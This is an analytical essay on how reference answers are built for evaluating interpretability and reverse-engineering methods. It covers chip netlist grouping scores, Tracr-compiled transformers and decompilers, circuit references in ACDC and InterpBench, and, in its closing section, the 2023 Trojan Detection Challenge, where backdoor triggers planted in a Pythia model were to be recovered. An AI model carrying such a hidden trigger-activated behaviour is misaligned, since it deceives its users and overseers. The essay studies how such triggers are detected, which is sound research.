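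The 12-gate example shows a problem with this threshold, because an answer with no groups scores 0.61. Their own results suggest the same problem. For each design, they also published the number of pairs on which the method and the reference agree or disagree, which is enough to calculate the ARI. For a floating-point adder with 741 cells, the NMI is 0.63 but the ARI is only about 0.08. For a memory controller, the NMI is 0.79 and the ARI is about 0.39.

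*Fast community structure local uncovering by independent vertex-centred process* (2015), a paper on finding groups in networks, gives a reason for such gaps. It treats the ARI as a test of whether the groups are identical, and notes that NMI stays high when a method returns several groups instead of one. The floating-point adder fits this description. The reference groups 38,166 pairs together (counting each pair in both orders), and the method kept only 1,932 of them together, about 5%. The reported "accuracy" for the same design is 0.93, but this is the plain Rand index, and nearly all of the agreement comes from pairs that both partitions keep apart.

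A method with an ARI of 0.08 might still have found small units that a designer would recognise. In a signal-processing design from the same study, one block handles the low four bits of a value and a second handles the high four, with a carry wire from the first to the second. Reporting two four-bit blocks would describe the hardware accurately, but it would count as a split against a reference with one eight-bit word. The pair counts show that the floating-point adder's answer is much finer than the reference, but we would have to inspect the groups to find out whether they are sensible.

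Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues also used the reference to tune their method. They tried several limits on distance and structural difference and kept the pair with the highest average NMI, which tunes the method towards the level of detail in these designers' code. That is reasonable if later users want the same level, but it makes the score weaker evidence that the level is natural to the circuit.

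### Adding a second number

*A survey of algorithmic methods in IC reverse engineering* (2021) criticized the lack of a uniform way to evaluate the field's methods. Five years later, Karadağ and colleagues still found metrics that do not translate from one method to another, and recommended reporting several established ones where possible. A second metric helps most if it responds differently to merges and splits.

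Recent work has begun to do this. *Layout and Dataflow Analysis* (Xu and Pagliarini, 2026) presents LADA, a method that groups flip-flops (one-bit storage elements) into registers. LADA extends an earlier tool, DANA, by using each flip-flop's position on the chip. The paper takes its reference from register names in the RTL and reports both NMI and purity. Purity is the share of flip-flops that belong to the most common register in their recovered group. In the 12-gate example, with modules in place of registers, purity is 0.67 for the merge, 1 for the split and 0.92 for the misplaced gate.

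Two of their results for DANA would look alike if they had reported only NMI, which was 0.665 on a design for the hash function SHA-3 and 0.718 on one for the cipher AES. But purity was 1.000 on SHA-3 and 0.257 on AES. On SHA-3, DANA split registers but never mixed two in the same group. On AES, about three quarters of the flip-flops were in a group where a different register was the most common.

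Neither NMI nor purity shows whether the SHA-3 split was a good one. The SHA-3 standard treats the algorithm's 1,600-bit state as 25 lanes of 64 bits. If a designer declares the state as one register and a method returns the lanes, NMI falls even though the method's division matches the standard's. If the method returns arbitrary fragments of the register instead, purity is still 1. LADA raised the NMI on this design to 0.993, so it matched the designer's registers almost exactly, as its developers intended.

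Purity never falls when a method splits a group further, so it doesn't penalize needless splits. Across 60 other designs, LADA raised average NMI from 0.871 to 0.896 and left average purity unchanged at 0.778. Xu and Pagliarini conclude that LADA groups registers more accurately without mixing them more. The averages support that, but they don't show how many of the remaining mixed groups are defensible merges, such as joining two halves of a value that the code stores under separate names.

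Synthesis settings can matter more than the choice of method. Clock gating saves power by stopping the clock to registers that don't need to change. When Xu and Pagliarini synthesised DANA's nine original test designs without it, DANA's average NMI fell from 0.858 to 0.557. DANA uses clock wires as evidence, so much of this drop is probably a real loss of ability. Even a different gate library made a small difference, with 0.858 against 0.88 in DANA's original study. Anyone comparing NMIs across papers should therefore be careful with gaps of a few hundredths.

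### Scoring labels instead of groups

A method can avoid partition scores by giving each gate a type. *GNN-RE* (Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) trained a graph neural network to classify each gate using information from the gates around it. In the main task, the possible labels were adder, subtractor, multiplier, comparator and control logic. The network labeled an average of 98.82% of gates correctly over nine datasets, and at least 97.75% on each.

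These netlists, which Alrahis and colleagues built for the purpose, were easier than most real chips. In a typical design, an adder and a multiplier receive the same inputs, and a few selectors choose between their results. The largest dataset pools 37 such designs, with 104,727 gates in total. Karadağ and colleagues cited only GNN-RE for lacking merging across modules, so few of its gates belong to two modules.

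Labels also determine which differences affect the score. One dataset has two adders whose outputs feed a multiplier. Both adders have the same label, so a method that merges them and one that separates them get the same accuracy. This merge goes unpenalized only because the score doesn't measure the boundary between the adders. The score does penalize merges between types. A method that groups an adder and a subtractor into one arithmetic unit has no label for that unit, so it must label each gate as one or the other.

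Some of the network's errors may be legitimate splits. The most common mistake, 40% of the total, was to label a multiplier's gates as adder gates. Alrahis and colleagues were not surprised, because multiplication generally involves adding up partial products. On a standard 16-bit multiplier from an older benchmark, the network labelled 89% of the gates "multiplier" and 11% "adder". A gate that helps to add partial products belongs to an adder, one level below the multiplier in the design. Some of the 11% may therefore be correct at a finer level of detail, while others may be confusions between similar-looking gates. Per-gate accuracy counts them all as errors. To separate them, an engineer would have to check whether each group of "adder" gates adds.

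## Why can a compiled transformer have several correct source programs?

Tracr's compiler discards much of what the programmer wrote, so different programs can compile to the same weights. A program can still seem a safer reference answer than a chip's module hierarchy, because anyone can run it to see what it computes and the compiler determines which layer carries out each step. But even when nobody disputes the program, researchers have derived different reference circuits from the same compiled model.

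### From program to weights

A RASP program works on sequences. It starts with two built-in ones, the tokens and their positions (which RASP calls indices), and computes new sequences from them. An elementwise operation applies a function at each position separately. A select operation compares every position with every other and returns a table of yes and no entries, called a selector. An aggregate operation then averages a sequence over the positions marked yes. The x-counting program from the first section takes three lines:

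```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The second line limits the average at each position to that position and the ones before it. Lindner and colleagues describe how Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph with one node for each operation.
2. It lists the values that each operation could output. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the sequence length are. It can include values that never occur in practice, but it leaves out none that do.
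3. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head.
4. It assigns these components to layers, so that each one comes after those it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. It fills in the weight matrices, combining components that run in parallel.

Most of the loss happens in the third step. By default, Tracr treats variables as categorical and stores them as one-hot codes. An MLP that turns one categorical variable into another is a lookup table with an output for each value listed in step 2. The weights store the table's entries but not the formula that produced them. For numerical variables, Tracr builds an MLP that sorts inputs into ranges around the listed values and returns an output for each range, so again only the function's results at the listed values matter. Similarly, two comparison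 rules that agree on every pair of listed values give the same attention head.

Tracr also combines consecutive elementwise operations. Adding 1 and then doubling gives the same table as doubling and then adding 2, so you can't tell from the weights whether the source had one line or two. The compiler works from a graph of the program, so swapping two lines that don't depend on each other changes the text but not the graph.

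### Two functions with the same table

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a neural network to read compiled weights and write the RASP program behind them. In one example, the network's program differed from the source but behaved identically. One program used abs(x), the absolute value, where the other used "x if x > 0 else 0", which replaces negative numbers with zero.

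| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abs(x) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x if x > 0 else 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The functions differ only when x is negative. In this program, x is never negative because it comes from selector width, an operation that counts the yes entries in each row of a selector.

Thurnherr and Riesen did not compare the weights for this pair, but Tracr's design shows when they would be identical. Suppose sequences have at most three tokens. The possible counts are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and both functions leave all four unchanged. Tracr therefore builds the same lookup table for both, and so the same weights, as long as its list of values for the count contains no negative numbers. Both programs are then correct, and a decompiler can only guess which one the programmer wrote.

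A slightly different pair of programs would have different weights but still always give the same output. Let a be the length of the sequence and b the number of x's in it. The difference a − b is also never negative, but an MLP with two categorical inputs has an entry for every pair of listed values, including impossible ones such as a = 1 and b = 3. For that pair, abs(a − b) is 2, while the other function gives 0. A decompiler could tell the two programs apart only by reading a table entry that the network never uses.

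Deleting the line with abs(x) also leaves the program's outputs unchanged, because a count is never negative. But the shorter program compiles to a model without the MLP that copies the count into a new variable. Although it describes the task more simply, it is a less accurate description of the original network.

### How often the decompiler was right

Thurnherr and Riesen generated programs at random to get enough training data. Their generator starts with the tokens and positions, picks one of five RASP operations, gives it suitable inputs and adds the result to the available variables. Later it starts removing variables after using them, until only one output remains. They discarded programs that Tracr could not compile properly and those likely to take minutes to compile. This left about 533,000 pairs, each made up of a program of 5 to 12 lines and its weights.

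They ran 10,000 of the programs on 1,000 input sequences each. About 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on every sequence, but only about 5% were textual duplicates. Thurnherr and Riesen noted that different programs might compile to the same weights, in which case one model would have several correct answers. They did not count these cases. Programs with the same text have the same weights, and programs with the same weights have the same outputs, so the share of programs with the same weights as another program should lie between 5% and 60%.

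The decompiler is a transformer based on the design of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. It takes in the weight matrices and outputs the program piece by piece. Thurnherr and Riesen tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In the first, it predicted each piece from the correct beginning of the source program. In the second, called autoregressive mode, it continued from its own earlier output, as it would in real use.

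| Result | Sees the correct beginning | Sees its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the source exactly | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Functionally equivalent to the source | 41% | 73% |

(The paper's abstract combines "more than 30%" exact matches from one mode with "more than 70%" equivalent programs from the other.)

In autoregressive mode, about 47% of the answers were functionally equivalent to the source program but did not match it, 18% compiled but behaved differently, and 9% did not compile. An exact-match score would therefore reject nearly two thirds of the answers that behave correctly.

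The decompiler produced more working programs when it had less help, continuing from its own output instead of the source program's text. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that this lets it stay consistent with its earlier choices. For example, it may put the computations of two independent variables in the opposite order from the source. If it has to continue from the source's text, it can end up with half of one valid program and half of another.

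No method could have produced all of the missing exact matches. If abs(x) and its counterpart were equally common in the training programs and always applied to counts, the best possible decompiler would pick the right one half the time. With two such lines in a program, it would get both right only a quarter of the time. Thurnherr and Riesen tuned the decompiler by token accuracy, which also penalises harmless changes in line order because it compares the answer with the source position by position.

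The 73% also needs some care, because the test behind it may have missed rare errors. Thurnherr and Riesen define functional equivalence as having the same input-output relation, but the only test they describe is the one with 1,000 sequences. If they used it here and the sequences were random, a program that was wrong on one input in 1,000 would pass about 37% of the time, and a program that was wrong on one input in 10,000 would pass about 90% of the time.

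Testing on more inputs would help catch rare errors, but the test would still ignore the network's internals. The program without the abs(x) line would pass, and so would a program that counts when the network sorts, as in Sun and Toneva's task. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that programs with equal outputs can differ internally. The 47% therefore probably consists of both alternative sources for the same weights and programs that describe some other network. Compiling each answer and comparing its weights with the original's would separate most of them, but a mismatch would still need inspection because the weights might differ only in unused table entries.

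The figures are also for random programs, many of which no one would write on purpose. The rate of duplicates could be quite different in the dataset of 121 GPT-4-generated RASP programs that Sun and Toneva mention.

### Later decompilers

Thurnherr and Riesen's 2024 decompiler was about a thousand times larger than the models it decompiled, and it works only on compiled weights, as did Baker's earlier attempt in *Inverse Tracr*. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) have since extracted programs from small transformers trained on data in the ordinary way.

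Huang and colleagues first translate the network into a dialect of RASP. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace each normalisation step, which rescales the activations. It has variables for every path through the network, so it grows exponentially with depth. For two models that find the most frequent character in a string, the translation was 56 lines long for the one-layer model and 16,201,616 lines long for the four-layer model. Huang and colleagues then remove whatever has little causal effect on the output. This reduced both programs to three lines, which count the characters and choose the most common.

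The four-layer network therefore has at least two good programs, an enormous one that follows every path and a short one that is readable. Huang and colleagues choose the shortest program that matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. This convention is sensible, but someone who wanted to understand the network's behaviour on the remaining inputs would prefer a longer program.

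Among tasks where a model could handle inputs longer than those in its training, extraction succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and on 9 of the 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by fixed rules. Huang and colleagues report that different random seeds and penalties on program size can yield different programs, although these are often similar. For transformers trained to copy strings in which no pair of adjacent tokens repeats, they found two quite different programs. One collects statistics on triples of tokens in a per-position step, while the other uses only selection and aggregation.

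No one wrote a source program for these networks, so exact match can't be used to score them. A compiled transformer does have a source program, which makes exact match possible but doesn't by itself justify using it.

### Which parts of a compiled model belong to its circuit?

Many interpretability methods return a circuit rather than a program. To score them on a Tracr model, researchers have to decide which of the model's components and connections the program uses, and published studies have done this in different ways.

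Lindner and colleagues label each dimension of the residual stream with the variable it stores and match each layer to the program lines it carries out. This reference is detailed, but it doesn't list connections.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, needed such a list to test ACDC, their algorithm for finding circuits. ACDC works backwards from the output. It replaces the value on one connection, or edge, with the value from a corrupted input, and deletes the edge if the output hardly changes. Conmy and colleagues split each attention head's input into query, key and value. The query and key together determine which positions the head reads from, and the value determines what it copies. Their reference circuits have 10 edges for the x-counting model and 15 for a model that reverses a list.

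They scored ACDC by edge AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random edge of the reference circuit above a random edge outside it. With values from corrupted inputs, ACDC scored 0.679 on the x-counting model and 0.200 on the reversing model. When it replaced values with zeros instead, it scored 1.000 on both. (Guessing would give 0.5 on the usual definition, but Conmy and colleagues drew the underlying curve pessimistically, which can push a score lower.)

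Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced the poor scores to the reference. In the x-counting model, the averaging head needs each token's position to exclude later tokens, and it receives the positions through an edge from the input. Setting that edge to zero removes this information, so the head can no longer distinguish earlier tokens from later ones. Replacing the edge's value with the one from another input changes nothing, because each position has the same code in every sequence. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under the first test but not under the second.

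Conmy and colleagues used the circuit that the zero test requires as their reference, but they scored methods that swapped in values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the reference that matches the swaps, ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits perfectly. Miller and colleagues had also changed the other two methods to work on edges, which probably helped them. ACDC already worked on edges, so its improvement is better evidence that the mismatched reference had lowered the earlier scores.

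Much of the reversing model's program can be missing from a correct answer. The program, which DeepMind includes in Tracr's documentation, computes the length of the list, uses it to find the opposite position for each token, and copies the token from there. If all the test lists have the same length, everything before the final copying step depends only on position, so swapping values between lists leaves it unchanged. Only the path that carries the tokens should remain, and by that standard a method that found the length calculation would be reporting irrelevant parts. This may be why ACDC scored so much lower on this model than on the x-counting one.

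Conmy and colleagues also describe making position matter without using zeros, by randomising the position codes in the corrupted runs. The codes then differ between runs, so swapping them has an effect. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the task. The reference should include the edge only if working out positions is part of what the circuit has to explain, which can't be determined from the program or the weights.

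O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, used a different rule on four Tracr models. They counted a head's query, key or value part as belonging to the circuit if its write to the residual stream was nonzero. A constant write counts, so the circuit includes the head that computes the list's length even if every test list has the same length. Their reference circuit covers only attention heads and omits the MLPs that carry out half of a typical RASP program.

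| Study | Units in the reference | Rule for including a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues | Variables and layers | The compiler assigned part of the program to it |
| Conmy and colleagues | Edges between components | The model needs it when zeros replace everything outside the circuit |
| Miller and colleagues | Edges between components | The model needs it when values from another input replace everything outside the circuit |
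| O'Neill and Bui | Query, key and value parts of heads | It makes a non-zero write |

O'Neill and Bui's method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations with a few features at a time, to compare examples in which a circuit is active with examples in which it is not. A Tracr model does only one task, so its circuit is always active. To create inactive examples, O'Neill and Bui looked up which query, key and value matrices had non-zero weights, set the outputs of those matrices to zero, and added random noise to the outputs of the others. The method then achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on all four models.

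That score is weak evidence, because O'Neill and Bui used the same weights to define the reference and to choose which parts to corrupt. They say that one should expect good results on such a simple test. The score shows that the method can detect parts that someone has switched off, which is much easier than finding which parts a program needs.

The level of detail varies even within one study. Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on the individual dimensions of the x-counting model's residual stream. It found only dimensions that the model uses, but the resulting graph was finer than their 10-edge reference circuit. Someone would have to merge nodes in that graph before scoring it against the reference.

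### What compression does to the reference

Compiled models are unusually easy to read because each variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues compressed these models, as with the sorting program in the first section, to make them more realistic by forcing variables to share dimensions. A single matrix compresses each layer's output and expands each layer's input. They trained this matrix to make the compressed model match the original's output at every layer as well as its final output.

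The compiled x-counting model stores which letter each token is, even though the program only uses whether the token is x. The model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. Lindner and colleagues examined a version with 8, which mostly kept separate dimensions for whether a token is x and for the running fraction, but discarded the dimensions that distinguish a, b and c. After compression, "the model records only whether a token is x" is a better description than the compiler's labels.

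The sorting model's one-hot code for target positions seemed to become a single number. The average cosine similarity between the model's layer outputs before and after compression stayed around 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Penalising differences between layers during training therefore did not keep the reference exact.

Whether the original program is still correct depends on what counts as part of it. The compressed model still seems to work out where each token should go and then move it there, as the RASP code describes. But Tracr also requires the programmer to mark each variable as categorical or numerical, and the target position now has the wrong mark. Marking it as numerical would make the program invalid, because the final head uses the target position to select which positions to attend to, and Tracr's attention heads accept only categorical variables for this. If Lindner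 and colleagues are right about the new encoding, the compressed network has an accurate description that cannot be written as a Tracr program.

This also affects a proposal by Thurnherr and Riesen, who suggest adapting their decompiler to compressed Tracr models as a step towards networks that learn from data. The original programs would be the obvious training labels, but a label would be wrong if its model changed method during compression. The decompiler would learn to give that wrong answer, which would then count as correct in any test that used the same labels. Researchers would first have to check that each compressed model still implements its program, for example with interchange interventions, which InterpBench builds into training.

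## Does training a known circuit into a network rule out other routes?

An implanted circuit is a sound reference answer only if the training puts the whole computation into it. How far we can trust the circuit as a reference depends on which differences between the network and the program the training penalises.

### Training on swaps

Geiger and colleagues introduced the basic method, interchange intervention training (IIT), which uses interchange interventions to train a network instead of to test it. Researchers assign each variable V of the algorithm to a set of network components, Π(V). They run the algorithm and the network on a base input b, but set V and Π(V) to the values they take on a source input s. They then adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to the algorithm's.

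If A is the algorithm and N the network, the loss is

L(IIT) = Σ Loss[ A(b, with V from s), N(b, with Π(V) from s) ]

The sum runs over pairs of inputs, and "Loss" is any ordinary measure of error, such as the squared difference. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every pair, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, so each swap has the same effect in both. Real tasks have too many pairs to check, so researchers sample them.

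The loss doesn't have to reach zero for the algorithm to be a true abstraction. The network from the first section that outputs "true" only for two ones started with an IIA of 81.25%. After a single training step its hidden values are

- h₁ = 0.5012 × first input + 0.05 × second input
- h₂ = 0.05 × first input + 0.5512 × second input

and it outputs "true" if 1.0231h₁ + 1.0256h₂ is greater than 0.9488. If we run it on (0, 1) and take h₁ from (1, 0), the sum is now 1.078, so the network gives "true", as the algorithm does. All 32 swaps agree and the IIA is 100%. The loss is still above zero because it also depends on how far each output is from the threshold.

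The description "h₁ stands for the first input" is now correct by this standard, because the trace of the second input that remains in h₁ is too small to change any answer.

### Components outside the circuit

IIT swaps only the components assigned to a variable. Gupta and colleagues pointed out that the remaining components can do part of the computation without affecting the loss. In their example, the algorithm computes 3x + 2 and the network has three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit.

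One network that fits this description has three nodes: a copies x, b reads a and doubles it, and c is always 2. The output is a + b + c. The reference circuit contains only a. The table shows what happens with a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 4.

| Value taken from the source | a | b | c | Output | Output if a does all the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| a | 4 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
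| b | 1 | 8 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

IIT checks the second row, and a separate behaviour loss checks the first. Both rows are correct for any pair of inputs, so the network scores perfectly. But node b supplies two thirds of the 3x, and the reference answer leaves it out. An interpretability method that reported both a and b would be correct, but the benchmark would mark b as a false positive.

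Strict interchange intervention training (Strict IIT), which Gupta and colleagues used to build InterpBench, adds a third loss for the components outside the circuit. If U is one of them and y(b) is the correct output for the base, the strictness loss is

L(strict) = Σ Loss[ y(b), N(b, with U from s) ]

Swapping an outside component should leave the answer unchanged. In the third row of the table, the output is 11 instead of 5, so the squared error is 36. Training can remove this error by moving the doubling into a, which gives a = 3x, b = 0 and c = 2. Swapping b or c then changes nothing, and swapping a still gives 14.

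### The InterpBench models

Gupta and colleagues started with 16 programs compiled by Tracr and gave each new network up to four attention heads per layer so that some heads would be outside the circuit. They trained on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs per task, until the network reached 100% IIA and 100% strict IIA on validation inputs. Strict IIA measures how often swapping components outside the circuit leaves the output unchanged.

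Gupta and colleagues then measured each component's effect, which is how often the output is wrong after that component is swapped. In 14 of the 16 models, no component outside the circuit had an effect above 1%. In the other two, the largest outside effects were 4%, in a model that extracts the unique tokens from a string, and 9%, in the x-counting model. Most components inside the circuits had an effect of 100%. When they trained networks for the same tasks without the strictness loss, outside components often had large effects, so the gap in IIT also appears in real training runs.

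A seventeenth model carries out indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to" with "Anna". Its circuit is a simplified version of one that researchers found by hand in the language model GPT-2 small. In the trained model, every circuit component has an effect of at least 48%, and no component outside the circuit has an effect above 0.1%. The hand-found circuit in GPT-2 small is much less distinct. Its components have an average effect of 2.8%, compared with 0.9% for the others, and some components outside the circuit have larger effects than some inside it. These averages exclude the first layer's MLP, which has an effect of 99.9% but which the researchers did not study in the original analysis.

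Gupta and colleagues later expanded the benchmark to 86 models, adding ten from their own programs and 59 from TracrBench, a collection of RASP programs written with the help of language models. They accepted slightly imperfect scores for many of these, such as a strict IIA of 99.6% for a model that counts how often each token occurs.

They also fixed a weakness in the strictness loss. Training for the 16 main models swapped only one outside component at a time, which can miss backup behaviour, where one component makes up for another. Suppose the 3x + 2 network had three copies of b, each equal to 2a, and added their median to the output. Swapping any one copy would leave the median unchanged, so the strictness loss would be zero even though the copies did two thirds of the computation. For the later models, each training step swaps a random set of outside components together, with each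 component having a 50% chance of being included. Half of these steps would swap at least two of the three copies and reveal their effect on the output.

Training to such high scores may also put one circuit-finding method at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models by edge AUROC. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than every method except EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP estimates the effect of each connection from the model's gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes), and EAP-IG averages gradients over several points. Plain EAP did badly. The trained models had very small gradients, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that the perfect training scores may be the reason. If so, part of EAP's low score comes from how the benchmark builds its models.

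### Constants and combinations

Strict IIT does not fully determine the network, even when all its losses are zero. In the 3x + 2 example, the final network had a = 3x and c = 2, but a = 3x + 2 and c = 0 would satisfy every loss equally well. Both networks have the same reference circuit, node a alone. If we replace c with zero, the first network outputs 3x and the second still outputs 3x + 2. Whether c belongs to the circuit depends on whether supplying a constant counts as part of the computation, much like the dispute over the position edge in the compiled x-counting model.

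Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that outside components can contribute constants, and they tested their main models with other kinds of ablation. Replacing one outside component with its average had almost no effect. Replacing it with zeros, or replacing all the outside components with their averages at once, often had a noticeable effect. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Task | Largest effect of swapping one outside component | Largest effect of zeroing one outside component | Accuracy with all outside components averaged |
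|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's so far | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Difference between the fractions of opening and closing tokens | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| Spam detection from keywords | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Repeating tokens in a growing pattern | 0% | 1% | 64% |
| Sentiment of emojis | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the second model, zeroing a typical outside component changes the output on 75% of inputs. In the spam model, zeroing the circuit's components never changes the output, so a zero-ablation test would rank at least one outside component above the whole reference circuit. Gupta and colleagues say the zero-ablation results may mean that the circuits "are not entirely true", but they also note that many researchers consider the method unreliable. Zeroing a component can put a network into a state that no input produces, and these models were not trained to handle such states.

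The last column is harder to dismiss. Replacing a component's value with its average changes nothing if that value is always the same, so some components outside the circuit in the token-repeating model must vary between inputs or positions, in ways that matter only in combination. This could be backup behaviour, which the single swaps would have missed. Gupta and colleagues offer another explanation, that averaging many components at once can itself produce unnatural internal states.

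They also point out that the two models with numerical outputs face a stricter test, because an answer counts as wrong if it moves by 0.05 or more. But with a tolerance of 0.1, the x-counting model is still right only 28.9% of the time. It reaches 84.1% with a tolerance of 0.25, which is large for answers that are fractions between 0 and 1. A method that added some components from outside this circuit might describe the network better than the reference does.

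The reference can also include too much. In the model that returns its input unchanged, one component of the circuit has an effect of 0% under swaps. This doesn't lower the IIA, because the matching part of the compiled program has no effect either. A method that left the component out would lose points, even though no swap on these inputs can show that leaving it out is wrong.

### Unfamiliar inputs, and the inside of a component

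The losses cover only the inputs that training draws from. Node c could be 2 for every x from 0 to 10 and something else beyond that, and neither the IIT loss nor the strictness loss would change. A circuit-finding method run on larger numbers would then find c in the circuit, and that result would be correct for those inputs. A benchmark can avoid this problem by giving every method the same inputs, but the reference then describes the network's behaviour only on those inputs.

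The training also doesn't determine what happens inside a component. Gupta and colleagues train whole attention heads, so a network can solve its task through which positions a head reads, what it copies, or both. They therefore convert every answer to whole heads before scoring. If a method identifies only the part of a head that computes its queries, they count the entire head as found. This way the benchmark doesn't penalise a correct detail that the reference doesn't specify, but a method that identifies the wrong part of the right head gets the same credit.

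In the indirect-object model from the first section, the reference assigns each step to an entire layer of four heads, so the freedom extends to whole layers. One step finds a repeated name, another passes that information on, and a third raises the scores of the names that are not repeated. One head in a layer could carry out a step while the other three do nothing, or all four could share it. The strictness loss doesn't apply to the idle heads, because the reference counts their layer as part of the circuit. Two training runs could therefore produce networks that use different heads but have the same reference answer.

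Gupta and colleagues suggest training future models at a finer level, with subspaces (sets of directions in a component's activations) instead of heads. That would settle some of these questions, but not how the network computes the values in each subspace.

### Thirty more programs

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, wanted more implanted circuits to train a circuit finder. They used Strict IIT to try to implant 30 further programs from TracrBench, then reloaded each trained network and checked whether it reproduced its program's behaviour on new inputs. One program took too long to compile, 21 networks failed the check, and 8 passed.

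So a program with a known circuit does not reliably produce a network with that circuit, at least without tuning the training for each task. The 8 that passed may also be a biased sample, since tasks that suit this kind of training are more likely to pass. The check compares outputs, so it would detect a network that never learned its task but not one that learned it by a different route. We still have to rely on the training losses to judge which route the network learned.

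Tan and colleagues also looked for duplicates among the existing models, and left out 48 released InterpBench models whose circuits were the same as those of 8 models they kept. They left out one more because it was defective. InterpBench has separate models for many similar tasks, such as cubing each number, taking its square root and checking whether it is prime. A Tracr program can do each of these with a lookup table in an MLP, so it is not surprising that many circuits are the same.

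A circuit of this kind specifies where a computation happens but not what it is. A method that returned the same connections for cubing and for prime-checking could score perfectly on both. Tan and colleagues were right to remove the duplicates, since a circuit finder's training data could otherwise have included its test answers.

Their circuit finder, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), is a graph neural network that learns from 25 models with known circuits and then scores every connection in a model it has not seen. They also adapted PGExplainer, an existing tool for explaining graph neural networks. It looks for connections that preserve the model's output, so it can be fitted without known circuits. They tested both on 16 other models.

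GCL had a median edge AUROC of 0.946. Removing message passing, the step in which related connections exchange information, lowered it to 0.926. PGExplainer scored 0.950, and EAP-IG had the highest median. These figures come from comparing circuits at ten fixed sizes, and the methods ranked differently when Tan and colleagues used every possible cut-off instead.

| Method | Median edge AUROC over all cut-offs |
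|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 |
| EAP | 0.960 |
| GCL | 0.945 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 |
| GCL without message passing | 0.858 |

(The GCL rows use a different configuration from the first comparison, because cross-validation selected another one.)

A method can also have a high edge AUROC when its circuit differs considerably from the reference. The median reference circuit has only 5.7% of the model's connections, so a method can rank most of the reference connections fairly high and still rank many others above them. When Tan and colleagues limited each method to no more connections than the reference has, GCL's median precision (the share of its chosen connections that were in the reference) was 0.534, and its median recall (the share of the reference's connections that it found) was 0.462.

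Missing the reference's connections need not mean failing to explain the behaviour. Tan and colleagues note that a set of connections can preserve a model's behaviour without containing the known circuit. They compared GCL with edge-wise subnetwork probing, which searches for a small set of connections that keeps the output the same. The two had similar agreement with the reference, with an average precision of 0.489 for GCL and 0.509 for probing. But probing's circuits stayed much closer to the full model's behaviour, with an average gap of 0.047 against 0.179 for GCL. (A gap of 0 would be a perfect match at every size.)

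GCL learns directly from reference circuits, so it may also learn the benchmark's conventions. If references often include a component that has no effect, as in the model that returns its input unchanged, GCL can learn to include them. A method that relies on interventions would leave them out and lose points.

Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. They mention recent methods that prove a circuit agrees with its model over a whole range of inputs, but not that it is the only circuit that does. They consider models with circuits known by construction the clearest available source of reference answers. That is a good argument for using InterpBench, but it doesn't show that the known circuits are unique, and the ablation results above are a reason not to assume they are.

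### Planted triggers

In a language model with a trojan, or backdoor, a particular input (the trigger) produces an output that someone has planted (the target). Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had to find triggers that the organisers had planted, so this is another ground-truth evaluation, but with a hidden input string instead of a hidden circuit. *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (NeurIPS, 2023) describes the task as "discovering the triggers", so a different string with the same effect would not be the intended answer.

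*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition whose organisers trained a Pythia language model on 1,000 pairs of triggers and targets, with ten triggers for each of 100 targets. Entrants received the model's weights, all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80.

The challenge used two scores, both based on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how many short runs of words two texts share. For a target i with planted triggers Y and an entrant's guesses X, recall is

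Recall(i) = average over y in Y of [ the highest BLEU(x, y) for any x in X ]

For each planted trigger, the first score uses the entrant's most similar guess. The second score, reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), measures the BLEU between the target and the model's output on each guess, regardless of how similar the guess is to the planted triggers. The average of the two scores determined the ranking.

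Almost all of the winning team's guesses made the model produce the target (REASR 0.987), but they bore little resemblance to the planted triggers (recall 0.167). Maloyan and colleagues report that sentences drawn at random from text similar to the known triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17 by chance overlap. One baseline method had a recall of 0.131 despite a REASR of only 0.03. The winner's recall is therefore no evidence that it found any of the planted triggers.

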